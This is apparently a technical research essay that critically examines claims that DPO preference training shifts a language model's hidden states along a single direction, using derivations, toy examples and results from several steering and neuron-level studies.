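The preference vector changes with every pair of tokens. The embedding difference between "Paris" and "Lyon", for example, may have little in common with the difference between "Yes" and "No". *MetaSteer* states that the margin identity holds for one next-token comparison at a shared prompt and does not imply a common direction when the token pair varies.

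Two of the observations in *D-STEER* follow from the identity, so they cannot show that the direction is shared. *D-STEER* calculated the DPO gradient at a grid of points around a hidden state and found that the gradients all pointed in nearly the same direction. They had to, because for a fixed pair of tokens the gradient at every point is a multiple of the same embedding difference. The paper also found that $(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}) \cdot h$ increased after training, but this quantity is the preference margin, which any successful preference training raises.

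Raina and colleagues use the symbol $v^\star$ for the mean shift when they measure cosines, for a dataset-averaged preference vector when they describe the subtraction experiment, and for $e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}$ in their conclusion. Using one symbol for all three obscures the difference between one pair and many. They do not report how similar the embedding differences are across pairs, or whether the mean shift points in the same direction as their average.

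High cosines count against the simplest reading of the argument, in which training moves each hidden state along the embedding difference for its own prompt. The shifts would then vary as much as those differences do. For $N$ perpendicular differences of equal length, the cosine between each one and their mean is $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.1 for 100 prompts. Under this reading, cosines above 0.9 would require nearly all of the embedding differences to point the same way.

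A better explanation is that DPO changes weights, which all prompts share. Suppose the final hidden state is $h = Wa$, where $a$ is the input to the last layer, and write $u_i$ for the embedding difference of training pair $i$. After one gradient step on one-token answers, the shift for any input $a$ is

$$\Delta W a = \frac{\eta\beta}{2N}\sum_i (a_i \cdot a)\, u_i$$

Each prompt's shift is a weighted sum of all the embedding differences, with larger weights for training prompts that have similar inputs. Suppose two training prompts have embedding differences $u_1 = (1,0)$ and $u_2 = (0,1)$ and similar inputs $a_1 = (3,1)$ and $a_2 = (3,-1)$. Up to a constant, their shifts are $(10, 8)$ and $(8, 10)$. Each shift has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their mean, although the embedding differences are perpendicular.

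The shifts in this example are nearly parallel because the inputs are similar. Parallel shifts also require that the embedding differences do not cancel on average. With $u_2 = (-1, 0)$, the two shifts would point in opposite directions, $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$. Real training takes many steps and changes every layer, so this calculation only shows how a shared direction could arise.

### The need for a control

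The same calculation applies to ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of example answers without comparing them to rejected ones. The embedding difference $u_i$ becomes $e_{y_i} - \bar e_i$, the answer's output embedding minus the model's expected output embedding, while the weights $a_i \cdot a$ stay the same. Ordinary fine-tuning could therefore also produce shifts with cosines above 0.9. If it does, the high cosines would mostly reflect how light fine-tuning works in general, not anything particular to DPO. Raina and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. DPO on the same data with randomly assigned labels would be another useful control.

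Cosine similarities between activations are hard to interpret without a control. *MetaSteer* compared the final-layer states of different responses, segment by segment. For responses that shared only a broad genre (code, text or mathematics), the average cosine over six models was 0.75. Randomly shuffling the segments within each response gave an average of 0.78, so high similarity between raw states was not evidence of shared structure in the responses.

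Unlike the similarity between raw states, the similarity between the differences of successive states depended on the order. For responses to the same instruction, the average cosine between these differences was 0.31 in the original order and 0.06 after shuffling. The shifts in *D-STEER* are also differences, and subtraction removes whatever the two states have in common, so the results for raw states don't show that the cosines in *D-STEER* are an artefact. Those results do make it plausible that the inputs to a layer are similar enough across prompts to produce the pattern in the two-prompt example.

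The choice of hidden states may also favour a single direction. Raina and colleagues used one hidden state per prompt, presumably the state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. If DPO teaches a model to open many answers in a similar way, the shifts at that position will be similar even if later ones differ. This is plausible, since earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues found that aligned models mainly adapt their predictions for the first few tokens. Measuring the shifts at later positions would show whether the common direction persists.

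The other choice is $\beta = 1$, ten times the value in the toxicity experiments. Once training has raised a pair's margin by 3 above the reference model's, the DPO loss gives that pair a weight of $\sigma(-3)$, about 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight would still be $\sigma(-0.3)$, about 0.43. Training with $\beta = 1$ therefore loses most of its gradient early, which probably keeps the changes to the model small. A first-order description works best for small changes, so the finding may not hold for models that DPO has changed more.

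The range of preferences in the data also matters. *MetaSteer* uses DPO to train low-rank adapters for the attention weights on thousands of concepts, with prompts that name the concept the answer should express. For 150 concepts, it compares the adapters' mean displacement of the final-layer state with the difference of means for the same concept. The two agreed more closely for broad changes, such as the language or format of the answer, than for changes such as how an argument is framed.

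A single vector could align closely with the steering directions of many concepts only if those directions were similar. DPO training on varied preferences can therefore probably produce different shifts for different requests. OASST1 and Anthropic HH may contain one broad preference for helpful and harmless answers, which would favour one dominant direction.

The measured displacement is the change in hidden state when the concept is applied, so it may include the effect of the extra words in the prompt as well as that of training. A low cosine also rules out only the steering vector tested, and another fixed vector might fit the displacement well.

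*D-STEER* also needs checking before anyone relies on its figures. It is a preprint from December 2025, and it refers to its own analysis of singular values as "Section ??". It names one of its models as "Mistral-1.3B", which does not match the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in the other studies. Its reference list gives Jason Wei as the first author of *Jailbroken*, a paper on how safety training fails, whereas Yang and colleagues list Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. It does not report how many held-out prompts were used for the cosines. These problems do not show that the measurements are wrong, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than the preprint.

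### Subtracting the mean shift

The subtraction experiment looks like the strongest evidence, because it intervenes on the model instead of describing it. But much of the result follows from the cosines. Subtracting the mean shift from a trained state gives

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x_i) - v^\star = h_{\text{ref}}(x_i) + (\Delta_i - v^\star)$$

Subtracting each prompt's own shift $\Delta_i$ would restore the original final state exactly, and also the original probabilities if the output embeddings were frozen. This would work for any kind of fine-tuning, however complicated its effect on the model. Subtracting the mean shift $v^\star$ leaves an error of $\Delta_i - v^\star$, which is small when the shifts are similar in direction and length.

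The experiment therefore adds only that this error has little effect on the scores. That gives some information about the lengths of the shifts, which the cosines don't measure. This conclusion assumes that Raina and colleagues subtracted the mean shift and not an average embedding difference. The return to the original behaviour near $\lambda = 1$ suggests that they did, since there is no particular reason for an embedding difference to have the right length.

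The forward experiment added $\lambda(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-})$ to the original model's hidden states. Alignment scores improved up to a moderate $\lambda$, beyond which the answers drifted from what the prompt asked for. As described, this vector comes from the preference pair, so constructing it requires knowing which answer people preferred. Adding it raises the margin for that pair by $\lambda\lVert e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}\rVert^2$ regardless of what DPO does. A better test would compute the mean shift on one set of prompts, add it to the original model, and compare the resulting answers on new prompts with those of the DPO model.

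### Toxic neurons and offsets in the residual stream

Studies of single neurons seem to contradict the idea that DPO adds one vector, because they find that its effect comes from a very large number of small changes. These studies describe a feed-forward layer's output as a sum of fixed value vectors $v_i$, one per neuron, each weighted by that neuron's activation $m_i$. A neuron's key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly it responds to an input.

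Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an early account of how DPO changes these quantities. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2 medium's hidden states, then looked for value vectors that pointed in the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words or insults. DPO training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors barely changed, keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, but their activations fell.

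Lee and colleagues traced the lower activations to an offset in the residual stream. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic neurons, the hidden states for different prompts moved in a consistent direction, out of the region where that neuron responds strongly. They plotted this movement with the mean shift as one axis, so some movement along that axis is inevitable, and they gave no cosines for individual prompts. Still, they made a version of the *D-STEER* claim more than a year before that paper, and offered an explanation of where the offset comes from.

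Many value vectors in earlier layers had changed slightly, mostly in the direction opposite to the offset. These changes still contributed to the offset because most neurons in GPT-2 have small negative activations when they are inactive. If a value vector changes by $-0.01u$ and its activation is $-0.1$, the neuron adds an extra $0.001u$ to the residual stream. Thousands of such contributions can add up to a substantial shift along $u$.

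Lee and colleagues got a different result for Llama 2 7B. Its feed-forward layers compute each activation by multiplying two quantities, one of which acts as a gate that can block the other. Both quantities fell for the toxic neurons, which switched those neurons off. The researchers did not find the pattern of earlier value vectors producing an offset.

This is the same base model in which Raina and colleagues report a single direction. Both results can be right, since the training data differed and *D-STEER* measures final states without tracing their source. But switching off a neuron removes $m_i(x)v_i$, which is large on prompts that activate the neuron and close to zero on the rest, whereas adding a fixed vector makes the same change on every prompt. If several such neurons respond to different prompts, the direction of the shift also varies between prompts.

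Lee and colleagues also reversed the effect of DPO without subtracting anything from the hidden states. In GPT-2, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made those neurons respond more easily and raised the toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO. In Llama 2, forcing open the gates of eight neurons raised the score from 0.138 to 0.217, compared with 0.359 before DPO. The GPT-2 intervention restored toxicity by scaling up the toxic neurons, although DPO had mostly changed other weights. A successful reversal therefore need not undo the specific changes that training made, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the subtraction experiment.

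They suspect that DPO spreads its changes thinly because it penalises departures from the reference model. They contrast this with an earlier study in which ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks mainly changed the late layers. Comparing DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on natural preference data would show whether the difference holds there too.

### Small changes across all neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang and colleagues based their estimate for toxic neurons, 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, on four models that they trained on 24,576 pairs. They ran each original model with the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons set to their average values in the trained model. This technique, activation patching, isolates the contribution of the chosen neurons. For comparison, they also subtracted a multiple of a toxicity probe from the original model's final-layer states. The table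 gives toxicity scores from 0 to 1:

| Model | Original | Toxic neurons patched | Probe subtracted | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.310 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.350 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons' share was highest in GPT-2 and lowest in Gemma. It was 17% in Mistral and 3% in Llama. The Mistral figure is based on a DPO score of 0.191, but another table in the paper lists that score as 0.221, which would make the share 18%.

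Subtracting a single vector achieved much more of DPO's reduction in toxicity, from 50% in Mistral to 94% in Gemma. Stronger subtraction lowered toxicity further but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and it still fell short of DPO in all four models. This does not refute *D-STEER*, because the subtracted vector was a probe direction that separates toxic from non-toxic comments. Yang and colleagues did not try the mean shift from DPO, which could work better.

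To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how each neuron's contribution along the probe changed after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity, and the rest moved towards it. They divided the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups, by whether the value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the original activation was positive or negative. In all four groups, activations changed in the direction that reduces toxicity, which they present as a finding about how DPO works.

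This pattern follows from how the neurons were selected. The value vectors barely change, so a neuron's contribution to toxicity can fall only if a toxic value vector's activation falls or an anti-toxic one's rises. Every neuron in the four groups meets this condition by definition. Across all neurons, the correlation between activation change and alignment with the probe was only 0.001 to 0.004. Yang and colleagues conclude that the activation changes are largely random.

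A follow-up analysis of GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. It replaced the probe with three perpendicular toxic directions and found that 74.3% of neurons moved away from toxicity along at least one of them and towards it along another. This is close to the 75% expected by chance if an independent coin toss decided which way each neuron moved along each direction, though Yang and colleagues treat it as an obstacle to dividing the neurons into groups.

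None of this prevents the changes from adding up to one direction. Imagine 100,000 neurons, each of which changes the residual stream by 0.01 along a toxicity axis and by 0.1 in a random direction perpendicular to it. In 55% of the neurons the change along the axis reduces toxicity, and in 45% it increases it. The net change along the axis is $0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$. The perpendicular changes mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 32$. The cosine between the total shift and the axis is therefore

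$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 32^2}} \approx 0.95$$

This is within the range that Raina and colleagues report, although each neuron's change is almost perpendicular to the axis and nearly half of the neurons push in the wrong direction along it. A change can therefore be spread widely across neurons and still be nearly one-dimensional in the residual stream.

For each prompt, the changes DPO makes always add up to one vector, but *D-STEER* requires this vector to be nearly the same for every prompt. The neuron measurements cannot be used to check this in real models, because Yang and colleagues averaged activations over 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt, which removes the variation between prompts, and then kept only the component along the probe.

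One of their experiments gives indirect evidence. They patched all four groups of helpful neurons, again setting each neuron's activation to its average in the trained model. Toxicity fell to 0.139 in GPT-2, 0.278 in Llama, 0.260 in Gemma and 0.138 in Mistral, which is lower than after DPO in two models and slightly higher in the other two. At each layer, the patched neurons add a vector that is the same for every prompt. These neurons therefore do not need to respond differently to different prompts to reduce toxicity by about as much as DPO does.

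But patching overwrites the original activations, so the change it makes to the hidden state varies with the prompt. It also discards information, and all four models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped slightly less with the real text. The four-group patch also leaves out the neurons that DPO moved towards toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched only those neurons, toxicity rose above its original level in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2. The four-group patch therefore applies DPO's changes selectively and does not reconstruct its shift.

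### Behaviour and belief

Raina and colleagues conclude from the geometry that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe". They consider a shift along one direction too shallow to change what the model represents as true or good. This conclusion needs separate evidence, because the number of directions in a change does not indicate its content. If a model represented the truth of a statement along a single direction, moving its hidden states along that direction would change something very like a belief.

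The final layer is also a poor place to look for the difference between a model that has thoroughly revised its view of a subject and one that has only learned to avoid certain words. If the output embeddings are frozen, any training that changes a model's answers must change its final hidden states, so both models would show a shift there. *D-STEER* does compare earlier layers and finds that singular values are most concentrated in layers 22 to 30. This suggests that the shift is most uniform in those layers, but smaller and more varied changes in lower layers could still matter to the model's reasoning.

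Fine-tuning can be reversible without being shallow. Anyone who has kept the original weights can completely undo any fine-tuning by subtracting the change in weights, even if the fine-tuning taught the model new facts.

*D-STEER* evaluates outputs by their toxicity, overlap with reference answers, truthfulness on a question set, and ratings from another language model. A test of belief would have to check whether a trained model applies a principle consistently, for example when a question is rephrased or when the answer depends on the principle only indirectly. Raina and colleagues list beliefs that stay stable across paraphrases and counterfactuals as a goal for future methods, but they do not run such tests on DPO models.

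The neuron studies support the narrower conclusion that DPO left GPT-2 able to produce toxic text, though it produced much less of it. After training, the model still contained the value vectors that promote toxic words, and Lee and colleagues could reactivate them by changing only seven key vectors. This result is consistent with DPO having moved the hidden states along either one direction or many.

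## When a weight update and an activation shift have the same effect

Raina and colleagues inferred from measurements on trained models that DPO shifts hidden states along nearly one direction. A short calculation shows how any small weight change, whatever loss produced it, changes activations, and when adding a single vector can have the same effect.

### The average shift as a steering vector

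Let $\theta$ stand for all of a model's weights, $\delta$ for a small change in them, and $h(x;\theta)$ for the hidden state at some layer on input $x$. To first order,

$$h(x;\theta+\delta) - h(x;\theta) \approx D(x)\,\delta$$

where $D(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the weights. The shift depends on the input through $D(x)$. Averaging it over inputs gives a single vector, $v = \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)\,\delta]$, which Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, propose as a steering vector.

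The claim that $v$ has the same first-order effect on the loss as the weight change needs two further conditions. All the changed weights must lie below the point where $h$ is read, because later weights affect the loss without affecting $h$. The shifts must also be uncorrelated with the loss gradients. If $s(x) = D(x)\,\delta$ is the shift on input $x$, and $q(x)$ is the gradient of that input's loss with respect to the hidden state, then the weight change alters the average loss by about $\mathbb{E}[q \cdot s]$, whereas adding the mean shift alters it by about $\mathbb{E}[q] \cdot \mathbb{E}[s]$. For example, if two prompts have shifts $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and each shift lowers its own prompt's loss by 1, the weight change lowers the average loss by 1, but the mean shift is zero, so adding it has no effect.

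In a linear layer the relation is exact. If the layer computes $h = Wa + b$ from an input $a$, changing $W$ by $\Delta W$ and the bias $b$ by $\Delta b$ shifts its output by

$$\Delta W a + \Delta b$$

The first term varies with the input even when $\Delta W$ has rank one. If $\Delta W = uc^\top$, the shift is $(c \cdot a)\,u$, which always lies along $u$ but changes in length and sign with $a$. For example, with $c = (1,-1)$, the inputs $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ give shifts of $u$, zero and $-u$.

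Only the bias term is the same for every input, so adding a fixed steering vector to a layer's output at every position is the same as changing the layer's bias. Running DPO on this bias alone is therefore the same as training a steering vector on the DPO loss, and the first step follows the descent direction derived earlier.

A change in $W$ can still have nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector when the inputs are similar, as in the earlier example with two training prompts.

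### Where to steer to reproduce fine-tuning

A real transformer layer, or block, is not linear. It adds the output of attention to the residual stream, and then the output of a feed-forward network. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the block an added shift can best reproduce fine-tuning.

They analyse the gated feed-forward part found in most recent models:

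$$F(h) = W_d\left(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Write $m$ for the vector in brackets. To first order, changing all three weight matrices changes the output by

$$\Delta W_d\, m + W_d\left[\phi'(W_g h) \odot W_u h \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + \phi(W_g h) \odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\right]$$

Shifting the input by $\Delta h$ instead gives the same bracketed expression, with $W_g \Delta h$ in place of $\Delta W_g\, h$ and $W_u \Delta h$ in place of $\Delta W_u\, h$, but no term corresponding to $\Delta W_d\, m$. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering should come after the feed-forward part, where an added shift can also account for the missing term.

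The two bracketed expressions match term by term only if a single shift $\Delta h$ satisfies both $W_g \Delta h = \Delta W_g\, h$ and $W_u \Delta h = \Delta W_u\, h$. Together, these conditions usually contain far more equations than $\Delta h$ has components, and their right-hand sides change with $h$. The analysis therefore supports input-dependent steering but gives no reason to expect a fixed vector to be enough.

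Steering the feed-forward output alone also misses changes to attention. In a Llama 3.2 model, Adila and colleagues found that this output made up only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the block's output. They therefore steer after the block, once its outputs have been added to the residual stream. Adding the shift $h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$ there reproduces any fine-tuned model exactly, by definition. Whether a simple function of the original hidden state can approximate this shift remains open.

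Their main method replaces $h$ with $h + W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$ after every block, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are narrow trained matrices and $\phi$ may be the identity. This can still differ from fine-tuning. Suppose a block takes a single number $x$ and computes $x + F(x)$, where $F(x) = \max(x, 0)$. Inputs of 1 and −1 give outputs of 2 and −1. Fine-tuning can triple $F$, which changes the outputs to 4 and −1. A linear adapter, where $\phi$ is the identity, multiplies the whole output by a constant, so raising 2 to 4 also turns −1 into −2. Adding a fixed vector that raises 2 to 4 turns −1 into 1.

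With $W_1$ and $W_2$ of rank 8, the adapters had about 0.04% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. On six question-answering and reasoning tests, the preprint reports average accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, while the ICML abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives the gap as 0.4% to 1.5%. These models all learned from example answers by supervised training. In a reinforcement-learning experiment on mathematics problems, the adapters raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.2% to about 84%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a trained low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix, reached 81.5%. None of the experiments used a preference loss.

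The derivation is about hidden states, and similar accuracy doesn't show that the adapters produced the same ones as full fine-tuning. Training LoRA and the adapters together gives more direct evidence. On 100 prompts, the shifts they produced were strongly correlated within each layer. Adila and colleagues explain this with a simplified model, in which both updates start from the same error in the layer's output, multiplied by different inputs. The two therefore start with similar output directions, although joint training may have strengthened the resemblance, because both sets of parameters were reducing the same error.

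### How much a fixed vector can recover

Adila and colleagues also trained one fixed vector per block, and a rank-one adapter that adds one direction with an input-dependent strength. The table gives the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Model | Fixed vector | Rank-one adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
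| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Letting the strength vary helped on three of the four models. The fixed vectors still came fairly close to full fine-tuning. Later layers can turn the same shift into different effects on different inputs, as in the earlier multiple-choice example, so this result need not conflict with the linear-layer calculation.

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then trained fixed steering vectors to make the original models imitate the trained ones. With one vector in each chosen layer, the original models recovered more than 85% of the improvement on most tasks. When the researchers steered only one layer, vectors in the lower and middle layers worked well, but those near the output did not. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved the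 results at all four late layers tested. A constant strength with the same number of parameters did not bring the same improvement, so the gain came from adapting the strength to the input.

Fixed vectors also did much worse at imitating models that had not been trained by reinforcement learning, and worse still as those models differed more from the original. Cai and colleagues attribute this to corrections that vary more with the input. Their objective was to imitate another model's outputs, without preference pairs, so the 85% figure cannot be applied to DPO.

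A successful vector also does not show in which direction training moved the model. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in succession, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to all earlier ones in the same layer. On science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first set alone and 62.0% with the eighth alone. Perpendicular directions can evidently produce similar improvements.

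### Value and output updates against query and key updates

The place of a weight change inside the attention part also affects whether its shifts share a direction. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, presented at ICML 2026, proves this for linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax function. For token vectors $x_j$, the output at position $t$ is

$$o_t = W_O W_V \sum_j (q_t \cdot k_j)\, x_j$$

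where the query $q_t = W_Q x_t$ and the keys $k_j = W_K x_j$ determine how much weight each earlier token receives. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what attention writes into the residual stream.

The result follows from substituting a rank-one change $bc^\top$ into each matrix. Added to $W_V$, it shifts the output by

$$\left[\sum_j (q_t \cdot k_j)(c \cdot x_j)\right] W_O b$$

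The bracket is a single number, so every shift lies along $W_O b$, whatever the data. Added to $W_O$, the change gives shifts along $b$ in the same way. Added to $W_Q$, it gives

$$(c \cdot x_t)\, W_O W_V \sum_j (b \cdot k_j)\, x_j$$

and now the direction depends on the other tokens in the context. Suppose $W_O W_V$ and $W_K$ are identity matrices, $b = (1,1)$ and $c \cdot x_t = 1$. A context that contains only the token $(1,0)$ gives a shift of $(1,0)$, while a context that contains only $(0,1)$ gives a shift of $(0,1)$. The two are perpendicular, although the weight change is the same.

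In the experiments in *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, updates to the value and output matrices produced exactly rank-one shifts. Updates to the query and key matrices produced less concentrated shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all four matrices were trainable, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully, and their effects did not simply add to those of the value and output changes. The training was supervised, with no preference loss.

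The theorem guarantees a shift along a fixed direction, but the size and sign of the shift depend on the number in the bracket, which varies with the context. Most models also have several attention heads that weight the context differently, so a rank-one change to the combined value matrix can add a vector in a different direction for each head, in proportions that depend on the input. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many matrices in many layers by more than rank one, so the theorem cannot explain why *D-STEER* found nearly parallel shifts after DPO. That pattern, if it is real, has to come from the data or from the course of training.

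### Steering features with a preference loss

The results so far come from supervised training or reinforcement learning. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) instead train a steering method on a preference loss and relate it to LoRA. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many correspond to recognisable concepts such as list formatting or flattery.

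At one layer of a frozen model, a trained adapter computes $z = W_a x + b_a$ from the hidden state $x$, with one entry per feature. The adapter then moves each entry towards zero by a learned threshold, and sets entries smaller than the threshold in magnitude to zero. The resulting vector $v(x)$ gives the amount of each feature to add or subtract. The steered state is $x + W_{\text{dec}}\, v(x)$, where the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions.

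Ferrao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a restricted kind of low-rank weight update. Take inputs on which the same set $S$ of features is active, with the same signs. On these inputs, $v(x)$ is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, so the next linear layer $W$ behaves as if its weights were

$$W + W\, W_{\text{dec},S}\, W_{a,S}$$

with an added bias. The change has rank at most $|S|$, the number of active features. On average, about 95 features were active per token in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 58 in the 9-billion-parameter one.

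LoRA adds the same matrix for every input, whereas here the matrix changes with the set of active features. Equivalence is much easier to achieve when the weight update can depend on the input, because for nonzero $x$, any shift $\Delta(x)$ has the same effect on the next layer as the rank-one weight change $W\Delta(x)\,x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$. The informative part of the theorem is therefore the restriction to a limited number of feature directions.

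Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter with SimPO, a method related to DPO that compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and uses no reference model. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the adapter lowered this loss from 6.99 to 2.58, close to the 2.19 that full training reached. On the larger model, it lowered the loss from 6.09 to 2.46, below the 2.74 of a fully trained public version. They report that fixed vectors did not lower the loss adequately by comparison, which suggests that the preferences in their data required shifts that depend on the input.

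The adapter and full training produced similar losses but very different scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The larger model scored 75.7% in its original form, 77.8% after full training and zero with the adapter. The adapter lowered the loss mainly by changing presentation. When the researchers switched off its effect on features for style and formatting in the smaller model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12. Switching off its effect on features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised the loss only to 2.63.

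### How far the linear approximation reaches

All the first-order results assume small changes. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured how small they must be by moving the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B in random directions. They compared the loss at $\theta + \sigma d$ and $\theta - \sigma d$, where $d$ is the random direction and $\sigma$ sets the step size. Half the difference between the two losses isolates the linear part, and their average minus the original loss isolates the curvature. The linear part dominated at $\sigma \approx 10^{-4}$, but with larger steps curvature dominated and random changes damaged the model. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, curvature was a problem at every step size they tried.

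A further experiment tested the average shift as a steering vector. The mean change in hidden states at each layer after one gradient step on true-or-false statements was compared with a difference of means from 80 labelled pairs of statements. The cosine similarity between the two vectors peaked at about 0.58 in layers 19 and 20, but only at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. At $10^{-3}$ the agreement collapsed. Adding either vector to the original model's hidden states had a similar effect, and the gradient-based vector raised accuracy on held-out questions by up to 10 points.

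A cosine of 0.58 is far above chance for vectors with hundreds of components, but it means that only about a third of one vector's squared length lies along the other. The comparison covers one small model and one task, and it did not use a preference loss. Repeating it with a DPO step would directly test whether the difference of means resembles the initial shift DPO produces.

The accuracy gain is also less specific to the steering vector than it appears. In a related experiment, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko built steering vectors from random weight changes that happened to improve accuracy. On the same model and question set, the best of these vectors gained 10.7 points, while the best random vector of equal length, added at the same layer, gained 5.7. They write that their vectors beat random ones in nine of 14 combinations of model and task, but their table shows their vectors ahead in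 all 14. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, a gain of 1.2 points on the target task came with an average loss of 17 points on other tasks.

Even where each step is small, the direction of training can change from step to step. If the loss is quadratic with curvature matrix $H$, the gradient after $t$ steps is

$$g_t = (I - \eta H)^t g_0$$

which keeps its direction only if $g_0$ is an eigenvector of $H$. For example, let the curvature be 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and let the first gradient be $(1,1)$. The first step moves equally along both axes, but the whole path to the minimum is parallel to $(0.1, 1)$, about 39 degrees away.

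Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used ordinary supervised losses to train small transformers on several tasks, then on one task until they forgot another, and then on the mixture again. During the final stage, they tracked the few directions in which the task's gradients varied most. After 100 steps, the overlap between these directions and those at the start had fallen from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. In LoRA experiments on two small GPT-2 models, the leading gradient directions at the start contained about 15% of the squared length of the eventual weight change. The first ten training steps together spanned about 77% of it.

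This weakens any inference about the trained model from the first DPO step. A steering vector could match the first gradient perfectly and still miss most of the change that training goes on to make. However, the drift is in the weights, and the corresponding activation shifts may be steadier, since many different weight changes can produce the same shift. In the smallest model, the shifts at each layer were concentrated in a few directions, equivalent to between two and eleven equally important ones.

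### COLD-Steer: estimating one gradient step

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, turn the first-order link into a steering method. They estimate how one gradient step on a few examples would change the hidden state for a new prompt, then add that change to the original model's hidden state. For $N$ examples with losses $L_i$ and a learning rate of $\eta$, the estimate is

$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i D(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i$$

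Computing $D(x)$ for each new prompt would be slow, so they offer two approximations.

The kernel form uses the chain rule to write the gradient with respect to the weights as $D(x_i)^\top \nabla_h L_i$, where $x_i$ is the $i$-th example. This gives

$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,\nabla_h L_i, \qquad K(x, x_i) = D(x)\,D(x_i)^\top$$

The kernel $K$ measures how much a gradient step on one input carries over to another. For a single linear layer, it reduces to the dot product of the two inputs, the same weighting that can make the shifts from DPO nearly parallel. Sharma and Trivedi replace $K$ with 1 for every pair of inputs, arguing that examples of the same behaviour should have closely aligned gradients.

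With this unit kernel, the estimate no longer depends on the new prompt. It becomes a fixed vector, the negative average gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. For the DPO loss, this is the direction of steepest descent derived earlier, apart from details of how one averages over token positions, so the steering vector corresponds to DPO in direction by construction.

The finite-difference form keeps the dependence on the prompt. It computes the summed gradient $G = \sum_i \nabla_\theta L_i$ once, then runs the model on each new prompt with the original weights and with slightly changed ones:

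$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon N}\left[h(x;\theta + \varepsilon G) - h(x;\theta)\right]$$

Sharma and Trivedi used the DPO loss when the examples were pairs, and next-token cross-entropy when they had only wanted answers. They tested both forms on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, with 50 examples of each. The table averages their accuracies for the versions that used pairs. The last column is for a single vector that they trained with the DPO loss for two passes through the examples.

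| Model | Unsteered | Unit kernel | Finite difference | Difference of means | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The unit-kernel vector, which follows the DPO gradient exactly, hardly changed the models. It may have been too short. At the reference model, the DPO gradient includes the factor $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 for $\beta = 0.1$, while the cross-entropy gradient has no such factor, and Sharma and Trivedi tried multipliers only up to 2. With cross-entropy and wanted answers alone, the same method raised the average for Llama 2 7B from 0.55 to 0.70. The gradients may also have partly cancelled, since the best layer for the paired version was the 30th of 32 for five of the seven behaviours, and at that layer the gradients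 for questions with answer A and those with answer B largely oppose each other.

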